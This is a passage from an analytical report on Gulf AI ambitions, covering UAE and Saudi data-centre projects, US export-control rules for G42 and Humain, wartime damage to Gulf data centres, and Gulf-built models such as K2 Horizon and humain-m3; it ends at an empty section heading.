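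American data centre plans are larger than those in the Gulf. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus in the United States from SB Energy, which is owned by Japan's SoftBank, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). That is twice the capacity of the entire Abu Dhabi campus and ten times that of Stargate UAE. The site is in Ohio, and Nvidia is helping to secure land and power for its 4.25-gigawatt first stage, according to *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026).

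| Project | Announced | Financed, ordered or under construction | Running | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | 200 MW under construction | None listed in November 2026 | Epoch AI, U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Stargate UAE alone | 1 GW | The same 200 MW | None listed in November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Humain | 1.9 GW or 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | 84 MW planned with Nvidia; $667m of loans signed | No separate figure | Hancock, Arab News, The National |
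| All Saudi data centres | Not applicable | Not applicable | 467 MW in early 2026 | Hancock |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | 10 GW | First stage of 4.25 GW | No figure | Deutscher, Mitchell |

The consultancy BCG expects about 35% of the world's data-centre power capacity to be outside the United States by 2028. The Gulf states will share that 35% with China, Europe and everyone else. If they complete all their announced projects, they will be among the largest hosts of AI outside America and China, but OpenAI will still have most of its computing in the United States. Losing Stargate UAE would noticeably affect OpenAI, but the company could operate without it.

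### Humain's turn to outside money

Until 2026 Humain grew mostly on state money from PIF, which has told the companies it owns to rely on it less. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $72 billion and 6 gigawatts about $228 billion. The larger sum is about a quarter of PIF's $900 billion in assets. The $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is putting in this year would build and equip only about 70 megawatts.

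Humain is therefore looking for other investors. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion for a fund that would build data centres in the kingdom, and Amin said in October 2025 that he wanted to list the company in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing would bring in permanent capital and make it cheaper to borrow. But he also saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be asking the public to buy shares before it had done most of its spending.

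Outside owners might also help persuade Washington to allow chip sales. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates thinks Humain is seeking investors partly to prepare for a chip arrangement like G42's. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If it did, Abu Dhabi would be giving up control of its main AI company to keep its access to American technology, which would be hard to explain as a bid for dominance.

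Humain also plans a venture fund, which it first set at $10 billion and may make larger. Amin has said it will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said. MGX's minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic came with no publicly known condition of this kind.

The condition gives Humain some of the customers it will need to fill several gigawatts of data centres. It also makes the business harder to judge from outside. Suppose Humain invests $100 million in a start-up, which then spends $20 million on computing at a Humain site. Humain can report that $20 million as revenue, but the money was its own, and it makes a real gain only if the start-up succeeds or keeps paying after Humain's investment runs out. Some start-ups may also turn Humain down if they can get money elsewhere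 without the condition.

The condition clearly makes sense as a way of bringing an industry into the country. Saudi Arabia would get jobs and busy data centres whether AI turned out to be an ordinary technology or a decisive one, so the condition is some of the clearest evidence for an ordinary motive in either state's AI spending. Demand for Humain's computing did not seem to be a problem in 2025, when Amin told Semafor that all its data centres, including those under construction, were sold out. But demand has not yet been tested at anything close to the targeted capacity.

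### Damage and threats in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In the first days of March, drones struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). The disruption stayed fairly local, unlike some of the software faults that have taken AWS customers offline around the world.

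Repairs took much longer than they would after a software fault. AWS warned customers of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later in March, its Bahrain service went down again after further drone attacks, and the company helped customers move to its servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In July, satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain that Iran said it had targeted with missiles. AWS still listed disruptions in the region in September.

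Iran also threatened the Stargate site directly. In April, its armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show where the complex was being built, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Reuters reported no strike on the data centre itself.

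The UAE began to rethink the campus soon after the attacks started. By September it was quietly revising the plan, according to six people cited in the Reuters article in The Straits Times. The first phase is expected to go ahead at the original site with extra protection against air attack, while the rest will probably be a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and east. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

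Spreading the chips out makes it harder for one attack to destroy them all, but it also makes training harder. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, which is slower and more expensive between distant sites than inside one building. Answering users' requests is much easier to divide up. A dispersed campus would therefore suit the regional service that the two governments announced, but would be a worse place to train a frontier model.

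War insurance became expensive and scarce. The annual price of a $100 million policy against war and terrorism rose from $250,000 before the war to $5 million by April, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon quoted by Hoffman (2026) in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. The most cover a developer could buy for a single data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first phase of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion. The old limit would have covered about 40% of that, and the new one covers just over 1%. Prices may have changed since April, but Iran and the United States were exchanging strikes again by early September.

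A private developer would struggle to borrow on those terms, but G42 is backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, which can absorb losses that insurers will not cover. But G42's willingness to keep building is weak evidence of a strategic motive, because the first two halls were half built when the war began and abandoning them would have guaranteed a loss.

Companies now have to settle in their contracts who pays if a site is hit. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that negotiators have been looking more closely at force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from obligations that an event such as war prevents it from meeting. At Stargate UAE, such a clause could determine whether OpenAI must keep paying for chips it cannot use.

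Companies have reacted differently. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand, and Amazon announced its Saudi expansion months after losing capacity in the UAE. Pure Data Centres paused its investment in the region, according to the market-research firm Arizton. Arizton also reports that an Oracle campus in Dubai was hit. An adviser to data-centre operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were carrying on as before and others were waiting.

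Soliman (2026), writing for the Middle East Institute in May, argued that the attacks had not changed the fundamentals of the Gulf's AI plans. Those plans have survived, but Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that although Gulf funds can pay for the buildings and electricity, the projects could become expensive property with no servers inside without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clarity on American rules. OpenAI's commitment gives the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi some protection against that risk. The other four gigawatts are more exposed, because a hyperscaler that has not yet signed can build elsewhere.

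## American permission to buy chips, and what was given for it

Before July 2026, a buyer in the UAE could get advanced AI chips only if the US government licensed the shipment. Some buyers there now have a standing exemption. Before the US granted it, Abu Dhabi gave up a Chinese supplier, let Americans inspect its data centres and promised a lot of money. Saudi Arabia started later and still needs licences.

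### Huawei out, Microsoft in

G42 had built part of its infrastructure with Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment and chip maker blacklisted by Washington. According to *American National Security FOR SALE*, a report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee, American officials considered blacklisting G42 too because of its ties to Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI. Blacklisting would have largely cut G42 off from American chips.

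G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved computing work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The deal depended on a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, which Microsoft described as the first of its kind, and it let Microsoft audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 gave up some privacy by accepting the audits, but losing Huawei probably mattered more, since a buyer with a second supplier can refuse the first one's terms.

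In return G42 gained a rich American partner, but no general right to buy chips. When Sheikh Tahnoon asked the Biden White House for advanced chips, officials worried that China might get into Emirati data centres and use them to develop weapons. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule then sorted countries into those that could buy freely, those with a cap and those that could buy nothing. It put the UAE in the capped group, even though G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment.

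### A framework, then 35,000 chips

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule on 13 May 2025 and agreed to a technology framework with the UAE the same week. Under the preliminary terms, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to G42. The rest were presumably for American companies operating there.

The framework did not license any chips by itself. In June, Reuters' sources still described the campus deal as far from final. In October, Bloomberg reported that the first licences covered American operators in the UAE but not G42.

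On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) put the value at roughly $1 billion. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

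G42's approval covered about a third of its share for one year under the framework. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*), so its approval covered less than 6% of that number.

Humain received the same allowance as G42 when it was six months old, which casts doubt on the idea that G42 had earned its chips through concessions. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had said that it would never buy Huawei equipment, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, but it is much easier for a new company to make that promise than for an established one to remove installed machines. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats both approvals as part of a "compute diplomacy" that took shape after President Trump's Gulf visit in May 2025. If Washington was keen to sell, G42's concessions may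 have removed an obstacle without being the reason for the sale.

### Monitoring and money

G42's next concession was to let the US government monitor its computing clusters in the UAE. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official responsible for economic affairs, described the plan at a congressional hearing in February 2026, according to TNW. G42 would build a "common operating picture" of the clusters so that American officials could check for breaches of export rules. This is apparently the tracking system G42 is now piloting. Helberg called the system unprecedented and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the AI supply chain.

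The same month, G42 announced the Assurance Compute Framework, a set of standards for handling American chips. The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 can now shape the standards by which Washington will judge it. The same worry applies to the monitoring system, which G42 is building. The system's value depends on whether American officials could tell if some of the data were missing.

The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than three and a half times what Mubadala manages. The foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule. It is hard to tell how much the UAE conceded by making the pledge, because Emirati funds already held large American investments and might have made some of the new ones anyway.

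The UAE also made a narrower promise, to invest in computing specifically. When Washington eased its rules in July, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) recorded that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, but gave no ratio. If matching means equal capacity, five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi would require another five in the United States. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, the American five would cost about $190 billion, though other investors could pay part of it. Abu Dhabi would own a share of what it financed, so this promise too is partly an investment.

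Some of what the UAE offered was unrelated to AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the Iran war began, according to TNW. The Commerce Department then cited the UAE's role in that war as one reason for the new rule.

### What the July 2026 rule permits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026.

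BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods need a licence. The rule removed the UAE from two groups that BIS treats with caution, one for chemical and biological goods and one for missile technology, and added it to group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, through which states agree common limits on sensitive exports, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026).

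For most A:5 countries, BIS does not enforce a licence requirement on AI chips at all. A Japanese company can simply order them. The UAE did not get this treatment. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and then listed the buyers to whom it does not apply, the approved entities:

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Exception for military and dual-use goods | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
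| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None given |
| Any other company | Only if BIS adds it to the list | Only if BIS adds it to the list | Not applicable |

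The exemption applies only if both the company that receives the chips and everyone who will use them are on the list. The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors, so a ministry could buy chips for itself but would need a licence to pass them to Mubadala. Anthropic is not among the eight American companies, although MGX owns part of it.

Under the BIS rule, G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" within 270 days, by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a note by an American law firm, notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could mean American incorporation, a head office in the United States or American majority ownership, and these would leave Abu Dhabi with very different amounts of control.

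Only one sentence deals with MGX, and it appears in the explanation before the legal text. Morgan Lewis concludes that this sentence states policy but has no legal force of its own, so every shipment involving MGX still needs a licence or another exemption.

The rule may also help the UAE government invest in American companies. Some foreign investors must notify a US security committee before they invest in sensitive technology, and Morgan Lewis thinks the UAE government might now avoid some of those filings. G42 and Core42 would not, because their approval covers only chips.

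A company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS expects the whole change to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year. A data-centre builder therefore gains mostly certainty, since one delayed licence can leave a finished hall empty.

That certainty is limited. BIS issued the rule without public notice or comment, as export law allows, and could amend the list just as quickly. Its separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply, even to approved entities.

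### Saudi Arabia outside the group

Saudi Arabia has needed American permission to buy advanced chips since 2023, and it is not in country group A:5. The US government has not publicly explained why it is excluded. Israel is also outside the group, so exclusion doesn't necessarily mean distrust.

The Saudi case appears weaker or newer on some of the grounds BIS gave for promoting the UAE. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a title that only India then shared. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities on shipments of sensitive goods. The two governments had also had an AI framework for more than a year before the rule. G42 had been under American scrutiny since before the Microsoft deal, while Saudi Arabia's Humain was much newer.

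Saudi Arabia was close to its own agreement with the United States in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, according to AllMind, an automated news summary. The United States would look favourably on a negotiated volume of Saudi chip applications, though the details are uncertain because of the source. The agreement would still involve licences, and it would put Saudi Arabia in a position closer to MGX's in the UAE than to G42's.

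Humain is making itself easier for Washington to approve. It has renounced Huawei and signed up American customers and suppliers, and Soliman has suggested that its search for outside investors may be partly aimed at Washington too. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States extends similar treatment to other Gulf states. Humain could then receive a temporary exemption and face the same demand to become American.

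Humain does not urgently need new approvals yet. Its October 2026 plan with Nvidia calls for about 27,000 chips, which would fit within the 35,000 it already has permission to buy, provided it has not used that allowance elsewhere. Hancock reports that larger deployments are to begin in mid-2027, and those will probably need new approvals.

### The talks on selling G42

G42 began reconsidering its ownership as soon as the rule came out. In July 2026 it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake and were also considering setting up a new company in the United States, Bloomberg reported. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions, and TNW, which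 summarised the Bloomberg report, had not independently verified it. Neither G42 nor a buyer had announced a deal by early December, four months before the deadline.

The American firms Microsoft and Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have seats on its board, but BIS still treats the company as foreign.

Abu Dhabi might be able to meet the condition without giving up much, by setting up an American company to hold the chips while Emirati owners kept control of it. BIS might not accept that. It classifies Chinese buyers by where their ultimate parent company is headquartered, and if it applied the same test to G42, a shell company in Delaware would still count as Emirati.

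The talks are the best evidence that Abu Dhabi would trade control for access, but the access at stake is G42's ability to buy chips without a licence. If G42's approval lapsed, it would lose that ability and, with it, part of its business of owning machines that others use. The UAE would still have advanced AI, because government agencies could import chips, and OpenAI, Microsoft and the other approved American companies could install their own and rent out the computing.

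If Abu Dhabi cared most about controlling its own AI company, it could keep G42 under Emirati ownership, apply to renew the company's permission to buy chips, and let Americans own more of the machines on the campus if BIS refused. Selling a majority stake would protect G42's place in the supply chain and let Abu Dhabi keep a share of the profits, but Abu Dhabi would give up control of the company.

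However, exploratory talks commit nobody. G42 may be gathering offers to see what its independence is worth, or showing willingness in the hope that BIS will extend the exemption. The concessions it has made so far are smaller: it has given up a supplier and some secrecy, but Sheikh Tahnoon still chairs the board.

American ownership would remove the expiry date from G42's permission to buy chips, but the company would still depend on the US government for that permission. Even Microsoft's exemption in the UAE is an entry on a list that BIS can change. TNW goes too far when it argues that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right" and is therefore the only solution that would never need renewing.

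### Diversion to China

Critics of the chip sales worry most about diversion, in which controlled goods reach a user the US government would have refused. Smugglers can move the chips, or a Chinese customer can rent time on chips that stay in Abu Dhabi.

Smuggling is a real problem, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until a scandal forced him out in November 2026, acknowledged in testimony to Congress, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026). Washington was also preparing to blacklist a Singapore company whose controlling shareholder faces allegations of spying for Beijing, according to Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026). The UAE is a trading hub like Singapore, and BIS warns in its rule that illicit procurement networks could exploit the country's ports and airports. Still, inspectors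 can count chips in a guarded hall much more easily than follow small lots through a chain of resellers, so smugglers would probably not look first to the campus itself.

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that Beijing could end up renting the UAE's new computing power. Renting is harder to detect than a transfer of the chips themselves. BIS requires every end user of exempt chips to be on its list, but its rule has no specific provision for customers who use them remotely. Detecting such use therefore depends largely on the monitoring system that G42 agreed to build.

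The critics are less willing to rely on G42 because of its past. The Senate Banking Democrats cite a Financial Times report that American intelligence officials had caught the company providing technology that helped China improve its missiles. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its Chinese ties. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has argued that the July rule will strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Neither man is disinterested, since Al Kaissi runs one of the two Emirati companies that the rule exempts and Helberg was defending his own government's policy.

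The US government has weakened the case for singling out the UAE by approving direct chip sales to China. BIS approved the export or transfer of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon believed had links to China's armed forces, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). That is 25 times G42's allowance of November 2025, though the chips may differ in quality. A Chinese company that can buy openly has less reason to go through Abu Dhabi, but it might still do so to get better chips than the US government lets it buy, or to hide how it uses them.

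Huang's fall has given Congress a new chance to tighten chip controls. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has urged it to pass several chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wants export controls in the annual defence bill. Congress has limited direct power over licences, which the executive branch issues. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to look more closely at who uses the chips.

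### Computing moved abroad

Another objection would hold even if no Chinese user ever had access to the machines. As The Decoder summarised it in May 2025, the United States might give up part of its control over AI to political systems it does not fully trust by easing exports to the Gulf. A host government has power over the site's electricity, land and workers, whoever owns the chips.

The framework partly addresses this by reserving most of the computing for American companies. If G42 gets a fifth of the chips and American companies operate the rest, managers subject to American law will run four-fifths of them. Under the July rule, the American companies also keep their exemption after G42's expires.

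The matching investments are meant to address the rest, but whether they do depends on what American data centres lack. If they are short of money, Emirati capital allows the United States to build sites that would otherwise wait. If they are short of chips, each one shipped to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for a site in Ohio, and no amount of investment in American buildings will replace it. The case for the Gulf is strongest if they are short of electricity, because chips without a power connection can't be used in the United States anyway.

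Helberg answered that the United States wants to export AI chips. On that view, a data centre in Abu Dhabi is a sale for American chipmakers, and Huawei loses a customer.

### Emirati money in the Trump family's company

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, for about $500 million. Trump and his sons had launched World Liberty the previous September with Steve Witkoff, whom Trump later chose as his Middle East envoy. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee report that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

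In a second transaction in May, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues and backs with dollar assets. World Liberty earns interest on those assets for as long as the holder keeps the tokens. At a 4% yield, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the senators quote.

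The senators' report lists ten decisions that the administration then took in the UAE's favour, including the end of the AI Diffusion rule, the 35,000 chips for G42, and the approval of G42's investment in the American chip designer Cerebras. The senators argue that these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

Helberg rejected the suggestion when Democrats raised it at the February hearing. He said the UAE could have obtained the technology anyway, because the administration wanted to export chips. TNW notes that no authority has found improper conduct by anyone involved.

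The order of events cannot show that the money bought the decisions, and some of those ten decisions fit the theory badly. Ending the AI Diffusion rule lifted the caps on every country that had one. Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same allowance as G42 on the same day, though the senators' case rests only on Emirati money. The senators also describe MGX as owned by Tahnoon, but Mubadala and G42 founded it, and he is its chairman.

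The July rule's sentence about MGX is harder to explain away. BIS singled out the investment firm for favourable review without giving a reason, and MGX had used the Trump family's token to make a $2 billion payment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

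Forbes argued in February 2026 that the World Liberty deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis. If Forbes is right, they wanted something other than a return, and goodwill in the White House is an obvious candidate. But the UAE was seeking arms and quicker approval of its American investments as well as chips, so the payment is weak evidence of how much its rulers expect from AI. Goodwill bought from one president's family may also be worth very little under the next president.

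## Gulf-made models and ties with China

Two institutes in Abu Dhabi train their own AI models. On 3 September 2026, one of them released K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The same day, Saudi Arabia's Humain announced a slightly larger Arabic model commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. K2 Horizon is the best evidence that the UAE wants to build advanced AI as well as buy it. The MiniMax deal suggests that Saudi Arabia wants more than one supplier.

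### K2 Horizon

K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute opened in May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026). The largest of its six models is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. It uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters at a time, so it takes much less computing power to train and run than its size suggests.

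The institute trained its models from scratch. A year earlier, the university had built its K2 Think model on one that Alibaba, a Chinese company, had released for download. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that four of the six new models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. One of the six has an original design and nearly matches a conventional model trained on the same data, while using about a seventh as many active parameters.

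Many developers release only a model's weights, the parameters others need to run it. The institute also promised to release its training data, code and intermediate versions so that researchers could retrace how it built the models, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Cornelißen found that the data was still missing a day after the launch, but Xing's November paper lists it as part of the release.

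K2 Horizon is well behind the leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). A day earlier, the firm had given 62 to a Meta model that ranked third, behind two from Anthropic.

K2 Horizon probably also trailed the best open-weight models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a new version of the index in October, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. If that gap was about 3 points in September, K2 Horizon was more than ten points behind the best open-weight model. The new index takes 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to prepare a model for, so the older scores may have overstated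 how capable open models were, including K2 Horizon.

K2 Horizon may also have been cheap to train by Abu Dhabi's standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If the largest model read all 22 trillion tokens, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about two million hours to do that, which would cost roughly $6 million at $3 an hour. Experiments, data and salaries would raise the total, perhaps to many times that amount. But $6 million is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE, so K2 Horizon is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

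### Falcon and Allam

Abu Dhabi's other developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, has moved away from the frontier. In 2023 it released a Falcon model with 180 billion parameters, then one of the largest models anyone could download. Its recent models are mostly small or specialised.

Falcon H1R, an open model released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters. It scored 88.1% on a 2024 mathematics exam for American secondary-school students and outperformed larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. This is a strong result for a model small enough to run on a single chip, but the exam had become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

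The same month, the Technology Innovation Institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presented three Arabic models. They topped a public leaderboard for Arabic, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s TII launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). Alsuwaidi's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026) introduced the family's newest language model in October. The model specialises in the dialect and culture of the UAE. It too has 7 billion parameters, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026).

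Building these models has not freed Abu Dhabi from American suppliers. In 2025 Amazon described the Falcon models as trained on its own cloud.

Saudi Arabia's best-known model is Allam, an Arabic model from which Humain has expanded into a chatbot, Humain Chat, and a business product, Humain One, according to Arab News. Humain Chat launched in August 2025 with a 34-billion-parameter version of Allam. A year later, Humain went to MiniMax for a model more than twelve times that size, which suggests that its own team could not have built one as quickly.

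### What more chips would not buy

Gulf developers would have trouble catching up even if Washington let them buy all the chips they wanted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

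That ceiling is about 33 times the estimate for K2 Horizon, but a rich state could reach it. At the efficiency assumed above, the 34 megawatts of chips that Humain's Nvidia plan leaves for Humain or other customers could carry out 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Humain could then use as much computing as many frontier training runs, but if its algorithms were worse, the resulting model would be worse too.

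Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because developers use a great deal of computing to find better algorithms. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

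software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

By this formula, doubling a laboratory's research computing raises its rate of progress by only 37%. A Gulf developer with a tenth of the leader's research labour would need about 17 times the leader's research computing to keep up. That multiple depends on assumed exponents, but chips would be a poor substitute for researchers under any similar formula.

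The labour in the formula includes work done by AI. Tadepalli reports that the independent evaluator METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but argues that the share is below half once growth in research computing is counted. Even the lower estimate would leave a Gulf developer at a disadvantage, because frontier developers can use their newest models before anyone else can rent them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their successors. A developer in Abu Dhabi could rent the released versions, but it would then depend on a rival's product, and Washington could cut off access, as it did to Anthropic's best models in June.

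Much of what the leading AI developers know is secret. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A Gulf institute could acquire some of that knowledge by hiring people who have it, which may be one reason the K2 team has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris. The Technology Innovation Institute has ten research centres, but they also work on subjects such as quantum technology and directed energy, so the number of centres is a poor guide to how many people work on Falcon.

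Aramco's cash for Humain this year would cover about two weeks of what Anthropic has committed to pay, mostly for computing, in the year after September 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers. But Humain also has to use its cash to pay for buildings and customers' computing.

### Humain's Chinese model

Humain's newest model, humain-m3, is based on MiniMax-M3, which MiniMax made available for download in June 2026. Humain commissioned the Arabic version and MiniMax delivered it, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. In the headline of its own press release, Humain also describes the model as developed by MiniMax (HUMAIN, 2026).

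Humain's humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. It averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This lead in Arabic may not extend to coding or scientific research, which matter more to the argument that AI will speed up its own development. Developers can try the model as a research preview on Humain's platform. Humain plans to release the weights later, according to DoNews' machine-written article *沙特HUMAIN发布阿拉伯语大模型humain-m3* (2026).

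Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the arrangement gives Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure it can control, upgrade and adapt to local needs (quoted in Liu (2026), *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*). Humain can probably control how it runs the model. Upgrading it is harder, because MiniMax developed it and Humain may need to hire MiniMax again for the next version. Humain bought the model from a company with better technology, so humain-m3 is also a bet on access, though not a bet on the United States.

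Gulf state money has also gone into Chinese developers. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Aramco, joined a financing round of about $400 million for Zhipu, the Financial Times reported. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, agreed to buy shares in MiniMax's Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Both investments are small beside MGX's American holdings. A large fund may buy such shares simply to diversify, but they would still bring some return if a Chinese company came to lead the industry.

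The Saudi government is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues large American partnerships, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). Humain has promised never to buy Huawei equipment, but that promise does not cover Chinese models such as MiniMax's. However, Humain will probably need new American chip approvals for its larger sites in 2027, and Washington could include conditions on which models Humain uses.

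### Access by download

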